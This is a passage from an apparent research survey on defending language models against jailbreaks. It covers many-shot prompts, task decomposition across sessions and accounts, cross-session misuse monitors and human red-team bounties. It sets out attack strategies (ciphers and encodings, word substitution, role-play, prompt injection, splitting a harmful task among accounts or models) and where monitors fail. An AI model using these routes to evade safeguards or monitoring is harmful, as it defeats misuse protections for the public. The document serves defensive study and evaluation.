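Suppose $K$ is zero and training doubles $C$. The number of examples an attacker needs to bring resistance down to a given level then grows by a factor of $2^{1/\alpha}$, which is 4 if $\alpha$ is 0.5 and 16 if $\alpha$ is 0.25. That may be enough to protect a model that accepts only short prompts, but Anil and colleagues note that the longest context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million during 2023, a factor of 2,500.

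The team also trained models specifically on many-shot prompts, rewarding harmless answers, and got much the same result. These training prompts contained at most ten examples, so the experiment doesn't show what training on much longer prompts would do. Adding a warning before and after the user's prompt worked far better, reducing the success rate of one 205-example attack from 61% to 2%. The team did not measure how the warning affected ordinary answers.

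### Why an output classifier is harder to sway

A separate classifier does not need to learn from the text it judges, so its developer can train it to ignore the examples in a many-shot prompt without making the guarded model less useful. An output classifier doesn't even receive the examples. It receives the guarded model's answer, and a harmful answer will look much like those in the classifier's training data, provided it is in plain text.

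Sharma and colleagues list many-shot jailbreaking among the attacks that their output classifier mitigates. Their bug bounty, which paid outsiders to attack the system, gives this claim some support because none of the successful attacks used many-shot prompts. Some participants did report trying few-shot prompts, which are shorter.

This evidence is indirect. The system also had an input classifier, which could have blocked the openly harmful examples. The system refused 44% of ordinary traffic, and the paper doesn't report how many participants tried full-length many-shot prompts. The team's later automated tests drew partly on the work of Anil and colleagues, but the paper gives no separate success rate for many-shot prompts. A direct test would run an output classifier alone on answers to such prompts.

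### Detection by length

Input classifiers and exchange classifiers do read the examples, along with the rest of the prompt. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested how length affects 13 publicly downloadable classifiers, two of them in both a strict and a loose setting. They placed a short harmful or harmless passage in filler text from Wikipedia and varied the total length. The table shows the percentage of harmful passages that some of the classifiers detected, and the average for all 15 versions.

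| Classifier | 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 84 | 82 | 81 | 79 | 69 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 92 | 89 | 87 | 74 | 50 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | 88 | 85 | 80 | 63 | 33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66 | 38 | 26 | 16 | 15 |
| WildGuard-7B | 86 | 76 | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Average of all 15 | 73 | 61 | 44 | 31 | 23 |

The classifiers' accuracy on harmless passages fell by only about 1 percentage point on average, so length mainly made them miss harm. Detection also fell, by 33 to 41 points, when the team used real conversations, computer code or Chinese text as filler.

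To separate the effect of length from the effect of the filler, Chen and colleagues filled other prompts entirely with copies of the harmful passage. Detection fell by 18 points between the shortest and longest of these prompts, compared with 51 points when the filler was harmless. About two-thirds of the 51-point drop therefore came from dilution, meaning the harmful passage made up a smaller share of the text.

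To find the cause, the team measured attention in six of the classifiers. Attention is the weighting that determines how much each part of a text contributes to the verdict. In the longest prompts, the harmful passage received between a fifth and a third of the attention it received in the shortest. When the team hid the filler from the classifiers, detection in long prompts rose from 48% to 70%. The classifiers had therefore received the harmful passage but given it too little weight.

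Dilution should matter much less for many-shot prompts, because nearly all of the text is harmful. Even so, the six classifiers' average detection rate fell from 93% for the shortest many-shot prompts to 39% for the longest, which ran to nearly 60,000 words. Four of the classifiers account for almost all of this drop. Qwen3Guard caught all 320 many-shot prompts in the test and PolyGuard missed only one, so the other four must have caught about 9% of the longest prompts on average.

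One of those four, YuFeng-XGuard, gave no usable verdict on 88% of the many-shot prompts because the examples diverted it from its task. In-context learning can therefore affect a classifier as well as the model it guards. Chen and colleagues counted a missing verdict as a miss. A developer could instead block any prompt that produces no verdict, which would stop these attacks but also block harmless prompts that diverted the classifier in the same way. Sharma and colleagues' input classifier avoids this failure because it always produces a score, though the examples could still push that score in the wrong direction.

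### Checking a long prompt in pieces

Each example in a many-shot prompt is openly harmful, so a classifier can check the prompt in pieces. Chen and colleagues split long texts into pieces of 64 to 512 words and flagged the whole text if the classifier flagged any piece. With this method, all six classifiers caught every many-shot prompt.

The many-shot test contained no harmless prompts, so the perfect score doesn't measure false positives. In the Wikipedia test, the average false-positive rate with 512-word pieces rose from 14% for the shortest texts to 35% for the longest. With 64-word pieces, the average reached 75%.

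The rate rises because every piece is another chance to make a mistake. If a classifier wrongly flags each harmless piece with probability $f$, and its errors are independent, the probability that it wrongly flags a text of $N$ pieces is

$$1-(1-f)^N$$

If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of pieces, a text of 64 pieces has a 6.2% chance of a false positive. To keep the rate for the whole text at 0.1%, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one piece in 64,000. Real errors tend to cluster in the same texts, which makes the increase smaller than the formula predicts. But the published figures may be too low, because Chen and colleagues used a group of classifiers to remove any filler that looked harmful, and real documents would not be screened this way.

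Splitting also limits how much of the prompt the classifier can check at once. *Prompt Overflow* (2026) warns that no single piece may contain enough evidence of harm, even though the guarded model can combine evidence from the whole prompt. This is not a problem for ordinary many-shot prompts, where any one example is enough to trigger the classifier. For other long prompts, a developer could run the classifier on both the pieces and the full text, though this takes more computation. Chen and colleagues used a version of this approach that processed up to 2.9 times as many tokens as a single check.

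### Cost and untested lengths

Classifiers that read prompts have far more text to process than output classifiers, which read only answers. In 1,000 exchanges that Sharma and colleagues sampled from Claude.ai, prompts averaged about 19,300 tokens and answers about 600, so an output classifier would have read only 3% of the text.

Cunningham and colleagues reduce this computation with probes that reuse the guarded model's internal activity. The model has to process every token of the prompt anyway, so checking a long prompt this way adds almost no computation. But the team limited the test data for its probe analysis to 20,000 tokens, only slightly more than the average prompt in the Claude.ai sample. The results don't show whether the probes work as well at 100,000 tokens, or when hundreds of examples have changed the guarded model's behaviour.

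Sharma and colleagues likewise excluded training examples longer than 100,000 tokens from their experiments on classifier size. This suggests that their usual training data contained some longer examples. Their finding that larger classifiers are more robust may not hold at those lengths.

Some classifiers can't read a long prompt in one pass. In *AprielGuard*, Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues (2025) left Llama Guard 2 out of a test with texts of up to 32,000 tokens because it accepts only about 8,000. Another Meta classifier, Llama Prompt Guard 2, accepts 512, so the team had to split longer texts for it. A developer who cuts off the excess creates a view limit. To avoid one, the developer has to use a classifier with a longer context window, split the text, or restrict the length of prompts.

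### Training gap or length limit

When many-shot prompts fit within a classifier's context window, failures to catch them seem to come largely from how the classifier was trained. Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard are both built on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, yet Qwen3Guard caught every many-shot prompt and YuFeng-XGuard caught 11%. The base model's size and ability cannot explain that difference, which probably comes from how the developers trained the classifiers or had them give their verdicts.

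AprielGuard, a classifier from the software company ServiceNow, offers further support. Kasundra and colleagues trained it entirely on synthetic data, with examples of up to 32,000 tokens, and tested it on 282 texts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. It detected 96% of the unsafe content with a false-positive rate of 1%, and 98% of the attempts to manipulate a model with a false-positive rate of 11%. When it wrote out its reasoning first, it detected only 78% of the unsafe content.

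These results show that a classifier with 8 billion parameters can find harm in long texts. They are weaker evidence that long training examples produced this ability, because the team did not train a version on short texts for comparison. The test was also small, and the team built it by inserting malicious passages into harmless documents. Such passages may be easier to detect than a real attack.

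Better training may not recover all of the loss. Detection fell by 18 points even in prompts containing only copies of a harmful passage, so dilution cannot be the only problem. The underlying models may be less capable on very long texts.

Checking the answer is probably an adequate defence against many-shot jailbreaking as long as the answer is in plain text, though this judgement is based more on how output classifiers work than on direct measurements. Classifiers that read long prompts are less dependable. To find out how much training can improve them, a developer could train the same classifier with and without long training examples and compare detection at each prompt length, keeping the false-positive rate fixed. The harmless test prompts should include some with hundreds of innocent examples.

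## Dangerous tasks split into harmless questions across sessions

In a decomposition attack, someone with a dangerous aim asks an AI model a series of ordinary questions in separate conversations and combines the answers elsewhere. Unlike a request scattered through a single prompt, the full request never appears in any one conversation.

In a decomposition attack, every exchange may be harmless on its own, so a classifier that labels them all correctly still lets the dangerous task through. The other classes of jailbreak work because the classifier fails to recognise a harmful exchange.

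The classifier sees only one session at a time, so it can't tell when a harmless question is part of a dangerous task. If 10,000 people ask the same textbook chemistry question and one of them is gathering information for a weapon, the classifier makes the fewest errors by letting everyone through. Labelling the question "harmful" in the training data would teach the classifier to block the other 9,999 people too.

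*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers used the coding tool Claude Code against about thirty targets and presented the work as small, innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions.

### Combining answers from safe models

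Glukhov and colleagues argued in 2023 that users could assemble something forbidden from acceptable pieces. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested a version of this idea in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, using a capable commercial model that refused malicious requests and a weaker open model that an attacker could run privately.

In one experiment, models had to write working programs that contained a deliberate security flaw, with 300 test cases. Claude 3 Opus never succeeded from a single prompt, and Llama 2 70B succeeded 2% of the time. Together they succeeded 43% of the time, although Claude received only requests it had no reason to refuse. Splitting the task but giving every part to the same model barely helped, so the gain came from combining the two models' strengths.

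GPT-4 judged the programs, and no security experts checked them. The gain also depended on the weaker model. Mistral 7B already succeeded 24% of the time alone, and 50% of the time with Claude 3 Opus. Even so, the experiment showed that a developer can't prove a model is safe by testing it in isolation.

### How much splitting helps

Many early tests used questions that commercial models would answer anyway. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) built a harder test in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, using GPT-4.1 to rewrite existing biology questions into more dangerous ones. They kept a question only if safety-trained models refused it, weak models usually got it wrong, and three capable models gave the same answer. About 1% met these criteria, leaving 50 multiple-choice questions.

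A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, split each question and combined the answers. The table shows, for each model, the percentage of questions answered correctly when asked directly, when split by each of two methods, and when asked using the most successful of four other jailbreaks.

| Model | Asked directly | Split, earlier method | Split, improved method | Best other jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
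| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 45.3 | 50.6 | 18.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 41.6 | 46.0 | 46.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 52.8 | 65.6 | 67.3 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 52.0 | 68.8 | 56.7 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 68.4 | 74.0 | 70.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 | 88.7 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 82.0 | 81.2 | 86.1 |

Splitting helped most with the models that refused most often. It made little difference for o3-mini, which answered most of the questions when asked directly.

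The figures for direct questions exaggerate the gain because a refusal scores zero, while guessing among four options scores about 25%. When Qwen did all the work, including answering the parts, it scored about 28–33%. GPT-5's answers therefore added roughly 12 to 23 percentage points to Qwen's score, much less than the 44 to 49 points between the columns of the table.

GPT-5 answered only 48% of the parts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 42%, because many weren't harmless enough to get an answer. Real attempts to split a task can therefore leave evidence that a classifier could use, even though a perfect split would leave none.

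One objection to treating these attacks as a serious threat is that split answers help less than a direct one, because the person has to know what to ask and each answer lacks the context of the whole task. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues found that splitting the questions reduced accuracy on a biology test that the models answered willingly, which gives the objection some support.

The gain also shrinks when the attacker has a good open model. Qwen3-235B answered 73% of the 50 questions by itself, and its score stayed at 73% when splitting was used to add GPT-5. For Qwen2.5-72B, GPT-5 raised the score from 68% to 78%. Llama 3.1 405B gained much more, from 34% to 71%, but partly because it refused some questions when asked directly.

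However, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found contrary evidence in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*. They used one fixed procedure to split 600 harmful goals into five questions each and changed only the model that answered them. Four judging models compared the combined results. Within both the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, answers from larger models were often more useful for the harmful goal.

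Partial refusals offered limited protection. GPT-5.2 partially refused 19% of the questions and fully refused only 2%, and its combined answers were still competitive with those of the other models. DeepSeek's model fully refused 11%, and its combined answers were comparatively weak, probably because a full refusal gives the attacker nothing to combine.

Splitting is therefore a poor substitute for a model that complies, but it can help when the best models refuse and the attacker's own model isn't good enough. The evidence for biology is weaker than it looks in the table, because choosing among four answers is much easier than following a long laboratory procedure.

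### Split tasks for agents

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduced DecompBench, a more demanding test of whether an AI agent will use software tools to complete the parts of a harmful task. Its 253 tasks, such as altering audit records and stealing data, are set in a simulated workplace with databases, file storage and internal chat. A language model divided each task into three to nine parts, six on average.

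The team showed each part separately, without the original task, to three safety classifiers. Llama Guard 4 labelled 97.3% of the parts harmless, Qwen3Guard 96.5% and Granite Guardian 97.0%. People who reviewed 150 of the parts agreed with these labels about 95–99% of the time.

Blocking one necessary part may stop the whole task, so a classifier can be useful even if it flags few of the parts. One that flags 3% of parts would catch at least one in about 17% of six-part tasks, or fewer if the flags cluster in the same tasks. But an attacker could try again after a block.

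The team then gave seven agents both the whole tasks and the separate parts, clearing the conversation after each part. Six of the agents refused 88–96% of the whole tasks but only 5.5–17% of the split ones. They fully completed at most 2.8% of the tasks when given them whole, and 43–68% when the tasks were split. The seventh, Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused 24% of the whole tasks, and its success rate rose from 16% to 32% with splitting. This suggests that smaller steps also make a task easier, apart from any effect on refusals.

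Among the split tasks that the agents did not complete, 68–97% failed because the agent made mistakes with the software, not for safety reasons. More capable agents may therefore complete more of them, although two of the strongest tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, did worse than smaller models from the same companies. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute this to overthinking.

The agents worked in the same simulated workplace throughout each task, so their changes to files and databases accumulated even though their conversations didn't carry over. A company that deploys an agent could check those changes for harm. The model's developer usually can't, because it receives only the text that passes through the model.

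### Monitoring one conversation

The narrowest remedy is to judge a conversation as a whole instead of one exchange at a time, which can catch a person who asks for all the parts in one conversation. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested this on about 6,200 agent transcripts in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. In 582 of them, a user leads the agent through a harmful task in steps, and a similar number show harmless tasks for comparison. The rest include cases where the agent refuses and cases where a harmful instruction arrives through a tool.

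The team measured whether a monitor raised an alarm and when it raised the first one. It defined a harm window that opens when the agent first commits to a harmful step and closes when the agent carries out the final goal. The team gave no credit for an alarm after the window, which came too late, or for one before it, when the agent had not yet done anything wrong. For split tasks, the median window was 10 messages long.

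The table shows results for four monitors, all built on Gemma 4. The last two columns show results when false alarms are limited to at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

| What the monitor judges | AUC | Harmful transcripts flagged | First alarm inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation, for its overall intent | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
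| The agent's latest action, given the whole conversation | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Suspicious quotations from the conversation | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

The three monitors that used the whole conversation flagged many more harmful transcripts than the one that read only the latest message. But even the best monitor raised its first alarm inside the window only half the time. Most of the other alarms came too early, often during preparatory steps that were harmless in themselves. The timing figures are also optimistic, because the team chose the thresholds on the test data. Choosing thresholds on separate data lowered the figures by about 12 points on average.

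How much early alarms matter depends on how the developer uses them. An early alarm still stops the attack, and the limit on false alarms already accounts for harmless users. But a human reviewer who receives an early alarm may find nothing that justifies action.

The monitor that read only the latest message did fairly well because many of the agents' individual actions, such as sending a phishing e-mail, were plainly harmful. The test therefore provides little evidence about tasks in which every step is harmless. It provides none about tasks split across sessions, since each transcript contains the whole task.

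### Monitoring an account

A monitor that keeps a history for each account can connect questions asked on different days. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested how much this history helps compared with judging each question alone. They had classifiers distinguish parts of the 50 forbidden biology questions from parts of questions that models answer freely.

Llama Guard 3 scored an AUC of 0.60 on single questions from split tasks, where 0.5 is chance. Training it on similar examples raised this to 0.76, so the failure was partly due to a lack of such examples in training. It detected ordinary jailbreak prompts better both before and after the same training, with AUCs of 0.71 and 0.89.

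For the account monitor, the team scored every question a user had asked and kept up to 30 of the most suspicious ones for a second model to judge together. The AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard as the judge, but from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B. The smaller Llama Guard mostly failed to use the added evidence, which suggests that detection is limited by the judge's capability as well as by how much of the user's history it sees.

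The account monitor works better when it keeps the most suspicious questions rather than the most recent ones, because an attacker can fill a recent history with harmless requests. But at thresholds that caught 90% of attackers, 81–87% of its alarms were false, including when only one in 4,000 of an attacker's questions was harmful. (The paper calls these figures false-positive rates, but they equal one minus precision.) When the monitor judged each question separately, nearly all of its alarms were false once harmful questions became that rare.

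Giving a monitor the complete history may not help much either. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) gave a Claude model every message from all of an attack's sessions in order. The model's detection rate was only about half as high when the evidence was visible only across sessions, even though the text easily fit in its context window. A monitor that kept just 50 high-priority fragments held up better. The test was small, with 54 scenarios in each set, and came from one researcher at a security company, but it agrees with the earlier finding that selecting evidence matters.

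### Monitoring across accounts

An attacker who opens several accounts can defeat a monitor that keeps a separate history for each account. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a monitor that compares requests from all users. The monitor gives each request a suspicion score, then groups the request with similar ones from any account. If a group accumulates enough suspicious material, a language model reads the most suspicious examples together and checks whether they belong to one attack.

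The team tested it on cybersecurity tasks divided among several agents. In the first experiment, a standard monitor caught nearly every attack whose parts were in the same conversation, but only about 20% of those spread across separate conversations. The team then hid 50 of these spread-out attacks in harmless traffic and counted an attack as caught if the monitor blocked any of its harmful requests.

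With 10 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the cross-account monitor caught 81–87% of attacks and wrongly blocked something in 2.4–3.1% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor caught 75% with a false-positive rate of 2.7%. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the cross-account monitor caught 65.8% and the standard monitor caught 55%, both at a false-positive rate of 1.47%. The cross-account monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier and added almost no delay for 99% of requests.

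These gains are useful but uncertain. A difference of 11 percentage points is about five of the 50 attacks. The advantage also narrowed as harmless traffic grew, and real traffic probably contains far fewer than one harmful conversation in 100.

Six people then spent two months attacking the monitor with full knowledge of how it worked. They found ways to keep related requests out of the same group, and the team changed the design in response. The exercise also unexpectedly showed that the monitor could detect people developing ordinary jailbreaks, who tend to try many variations, sometimes from different accounts.

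Comparing requests by similarity can miss parts of the same task, because they may concern different subjects. Liao and colleagues trained a 22-million-parameter model to retrieve earlier questions that serve the same hidden aim, even when their wording and topics differ. It found more harmful tasks than much larger general-purpose retrieval models. More training examples can therefore improve a cross-account monitor, if the developer can collect the relevant questions.

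### Accounts and providers that nobody can connect

A monitor can't determine who will combine the answers, however much it is trained. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* by comparing two situations. In one, several accounts belong to people working on unrelated projects. In the other, one person controls all the accounts and makes the same requests from them in the same order. Everything the developer can observe is identical, so any monitor has to treat both situations alike.

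They also calculate the best that an ideal monitor could do, assuming that it understands every request perfectly. Suppose that each of the attacker's requests looks the same as $c$ harmless requests from other people. To block the attacker's request with probability $r$, the monitor has to block each of the harmless ones with probability $r$ as well, which means $rc$ harmless requests on average. Removing one necessary piece stops the task, so the monitor should target the piece with the smallest $c$. If $D$ is the sum of these smallest values over all the tasks, and $B$ is the average number of harmless requests that the monitor blocks, the lowest possible attack success rate is

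$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{B}{D}\right)$$

The test used 91 programming tasks with 11,393 harmless counterparts, and $D$ was 1,998. Stopping every attack would require blocking 17.5% of the harmless counterparts. A developer willing to block only 1% of them, about 114 requests, would let 94% of attacks through.

The result assumes that attackers' accounts look like everyone else's. If harmless users have long-standing accounts and attackers use new ones, a monitor can treat new accounts more strictly. Sun and colleagues found that, in the most favourable case, an ideal monitor could stop every first attempt while blocking about 0.8% of the harmless counterparts. Most of this advantage disappeared when attackers could retry. A real service also has many honest new customers, and the stricter treatment would apply to them too.

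Practical monitors did no better than the theory predicts. Sun and colleagues allowed them to block up to 1% of the harmless counterparts and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Within those limits, the best monitor stopped about 2% of attacks, and a version of the design by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues stopped none.

The two teams' results are compatible because the teams used different harmless traffic. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues mixed attacks with general coding and web tasks, which an attack's parts may not closely resemble. Sun and colleagues compared each part with harmless requests for the same piece of software. Real traffic probably falls between the two, but neither team had data on how often ordinary users ask for the same things as attackers.

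Splitting a task across providers creates the same problem. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, a monitor at Anthropic would have received only the harmless half of the work. The attacker could have run the other half on an open model on their own computer, leaving no record with any company, so it would be missing even if every commercial provider pooled its data.

Sun and colleagues suggest that developers could add the missing information, or limit what an attacker can do while it is missing, by verifying identities, requiring payment methods that are hard to duplicate, or restricting certain capabilities to authorised users. These measures make new accounts harder for attackers to get, but they can't stop people with separate, genuine accounts from sharing answers.

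### How many innocent users a monitor would flag

Even a fairly accurate monitor flags mostly innocent people when attackers are rare. In a hypothetical example, a service has 1,000,000 active accounts in a month, and 20 of them belong to people splitting up a dangerous task. A monitor that catches 80% of those 20 accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 16 attackers and about 10,000 innocent users.

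It would flag 16 attackers and about 10,000 innocent users, so only one flag in about 626 would be correct. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of accounts that belong to attackers, $r$ the share of attackers caught and $f$ the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0016%, or 16 innocent users in a million. No monitor described above comes close to that rate.

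A second check can greatly reduce the number of accounts that people need to review. Suppose a stronger model, or the guarded model itself, reviews all the flagged accounts, keeps 90% of the attackers and clears 99% of the innocent users. About 14 attackers and 100 innocent users would remain. A small team could investigate these 114 accounts, whereas reviewing 10,000 at ten minutes each would occupy about ten people full-time for a month. This assumes the second check makes different mistakes from the first, which may not be true if the same alarming words trigger both.

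Brown, Bhargav and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 1.47% per conversation, and regular users have many conversations. If an innocent user has 50 in a month and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.9853^{50}$, or about 52%. Real errors would cluster among people who work on sensitive subjects, so fewer users would be affected, but some would be flagged repeatedly.

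For these reasons, a single flag from a cross-session monitor is weak grounds for closing an account. It is more useful for deciding which accounts to examine more closely.

### What monitoring costs in privacy

To link conversations, a developer must keep a record of what people ask and search it for signs of bad intent. People discuss their health, legal troubles and politics with AI models, and some might stop if they knew a system was examining their history. Researchers and journalists who study dangerous subjects would attract the most attention. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and treat its false alarms as an ethical matter.

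They also found that monitors often raise an alarm when no harm will follow. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28–48% of transcripts in which the agent had refused at the first harmful step. The alarms had some basis, since these users had asked for something harmful. But the agent had already refused, so a review would have exposed the conversation for little benefit.

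Developers can reduce how much this monitoring intrudes on users' privacy. The account monitor by Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues needs to keep only a few of each user's most suspicious questions. A developer could also confine long-term records to a few subjects, such as biological weapons, delete them after a fixed period, and let people read them only after an automated check. But each of these limits makes it easier for a patient attacker to avoid detection. If records are deleted after a short period, for example, the monitor will miss a task spread over a longer time.

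Verifying identity is harder to do unobtrusively, and it would exclude some people who lack documents or have good reason to stay anonymous. Sun and colleagues mention privacy-preserving credentials, which can let people prove facts about themselves without revealing who they are. A credential that limited each person to one account would make it harder to open many accounts, but it would not stop several people from cooperating.

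Monitoring is easiest to justify within individual accounts and for subjects where a single successful attack could kill many people. The provider already holds the account's records, and reviewing its sessions together catches attackers who don't bother to hide. Monitoring across accounts intrudes on more people and is least reliable against careful attackers, so it needs a narrower purpose. Sharing users' conversations between companies would be even more intrusive, and attackers could still turn to open models.

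## What human red teaming shows and what it misses

Researchers can only test a classifier against attacks they have thought of. To find others, developers pay outsiders to attack their systems, a practice called human red teaming. A successful attack reveals a weakness, but a failed campaign is harder to interpret because the attackers may have lacked the skill, tools, time or incentives to succeed.

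### The first bug bounty

Sharma and colleagues tested their prototype through a bug bounty. They received 800 applications and invited 405 people, choosing most of them by having a language model score their applications for effort, skill and ethics. About 183 participated actively, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and had at least three blocked.

Over two months, participants looked for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team described the system's design to them and, for most of the programme, let them revise each report once after learning which answers had passed. The team paid up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the attack got the system to answer.

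Participants submitted 113 reports, and the team counted 85 after removing those that did not qualify or had been replaced by a later version. Under rubric grading, an answer passed if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. No report passed on all ten questions, and nine passed on more than six. When the team required the same level of detail as an unguarded model, no report passed on more than five questions, and no participant passed on more than six across all their reports.

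One report initially seemed to contain answers to all ten questions. The team traced this to a software error that let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the output classifier had flagged the answer. The team did not blame the classifier, but a real attacker could still have exploited the error.

The team's central estimate was that participants spent 4,720 hours on attacks during the bounty, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, though the total is usually given as "over 3,000 hours". The team based the estimate on usage logs and on participants' own reports of their time, which may be too high.

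Even 4,720 hours without a universal jailbreak is limited evidence. If attackers found one at random every 1,570 hours on average, they would still have a 5% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours. The bounty therefore gives good evidence only against discovery rates higher than one per 1,570 hours.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so its results do not apply to a classifier practical for everyday use. The team later built a version for the same subjects that refused about 1.74% of traffic. It stopped more of the participants' attacks in a sample, but they had written those attacks to beat the prototype. People who could practise on the newer version might have found different weaknesses.

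### High scores without dangerous answers

Participants earned money by scoring points on a rubric, which they could do without getting a dangerous answer. Sharma and colleagues found that the best reports mostly exploited the grading through harmless-sounding questions or very long answers.

In one submission, the prompt never mentioned the dangerous substance, yet the answer scored 8 out of 12 on a rubric where unguarded answers averaged 9.2. The team reviewed the answer by hand and judged it less useful for causing harm than an unguarded one.

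Participants who exploited the grading probably inflated the number of partial successes, but this also weakens the evidence that the classifiers are robust. Participants who could earn money with a harmless answer had less reason to look for a real way past the classifiers. They also earned nothing extra for improving an answer once it was half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

The choice of questions also affects the result. Only four reports answered the hardest question, while more than 30 answered the easiest. A bounty with only easier questions might have produced a universal jailbreak against the same classifiers. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that real attackers would need answered.

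In later bounties, Cunningham and colleagues changed the payment rules to address some of these problems. They raised the maximum reward to $35,000, reduced payments for attacks that answered few questions, and added a bonus for answers with at least 75% of the detail an unguarded model gives. These changes encourage participants to look for stronger attacks, though the bonus still depends on a rubric.

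### A week of public attacks

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a newer version of the system, which guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two.

Anthropic judged that one of the four participants had found a universal jailbreak. A second participant's attack was borderline because they had to supply parts of the answer to pass the last question and make substantial changes for some other questions. The other two got detailed answers to all eight questions, but their methods did not meet the contest's definition of universal.

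Anthropic counted 339 participants and about 3,700 hours of attacks, but these figures include only people who passed at least the first level. In total, 13,960 people tried the system, for an estimated 10,000 hours or more.

The challenge does not necessarily show that the newer system was weaker than the prototype. If attackers find one universal jailbreak every 3,700 hours on average, they would find none in 4,720 hours about 28% of the time. The two contests also used different questions and rules, so their results are only roughly comparable.

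The most successful strategies included using ciphers and encodings to get past the output classifier, and substituting harmless words for dangerous ones. Participants also succeeded with role-play and with prompt injection, which plants instructions to redirect the model.

Some conditions made the challenge easier than a real attack. Participants learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them and fix the weaknesses it found.

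The grader made few errors that mattered. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic estimates that an improved grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26%. The contest's length is a greater limitation, because all four successes came near the end and a longer contest might well have produced more.

### From answered questions to completed steps

Sharma and colleagues used their toy model of a 50-step process to estimate how much the prototype would hinder a real attacker. They took the 60% chance of getting a full answer from their most successful participant, who had answered six of the ten questions in full. With half-detailed answers the rest of the time, the average chance of completing a step falls from 0.95 to 0.77. Over 50 steps, the safeguards therefore reduce the attacker's chance of finishing by a factor of

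$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.77}\right)^{50} \approx 36{,}400$$

The paper reports a median reduction of about 100,000-fold, but this figure depends heavily on the number of steps. For a 10-step process, the same calculation gives a reduction of only about eightfold.

The result also depends on the assumption that success at one step is independent of success at the next. The table shows how the reduction changes under other assumptions, with the success rates for full and half-detailed answers unchanged.

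| How the attacker gets full answers | Reduction over 50 steps |
|---|---|
| Each step has a separate 60% chance | 36,400-fold |
| The same 30 steps always get full answers and the other 20 never do | 376,000-fold |
| The jailbreak has a 60% chance of working on every step, and otherwise works on none | 1.7-fold |
| The attacker can ask three times per step and recognise a full answer | 4.7-fold |

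The second case gives a larger reduction because the attacker always faces 20 difficult steps. In the third case, the attacker has a 60% chance of being as well off as someone with an unguarded model, so the overall chance of finishing is about 4.6%, compared with 7.7% for the unguarded model.

The bounty data offer some support for the second case, because some questions were much harder to get answered than others. A universal jailbreak is more like the third case, since an attacker who gets one full answer can expect to get the rest. The independence assumption therefore leaves out this kind of attack, which the classifiers were meant to prevent and which a participant found in the public challenge.

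The fourth case assumes each attempt is independent and the attacker can tell which answer is best. Amateurs may not be able to tell, so the reduction for them could be larger. Sharma and colleagues also believe their 60% figure overstates what most attackers could achieve, because it comes from their best participant, who received feedback from the graders. The range in the table is too wide for a developer to use the model to estimate risk.

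### How the choice of testers matters

Cunningham and colleagues later ran a bounty on a system in which a small classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In 569,000 queries, participants found no attack that got the model to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would.

Experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and substantial effort. A large bounty can therefore miss a universal jailbreak. Skill alone may not explain the experts' success, since their tools and time may have mattered just as much.

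This makes the results for Anthropic's next system harder to interpret. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking that system and found no universal jailbreak. By the same calculation as for the first bounty, this is good evidence only against a rate above about one per 580 hours. Anthropic said publicly that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for the system. That statement is better evidence about the attacks people had tried than about what a well-equipped expert could do.

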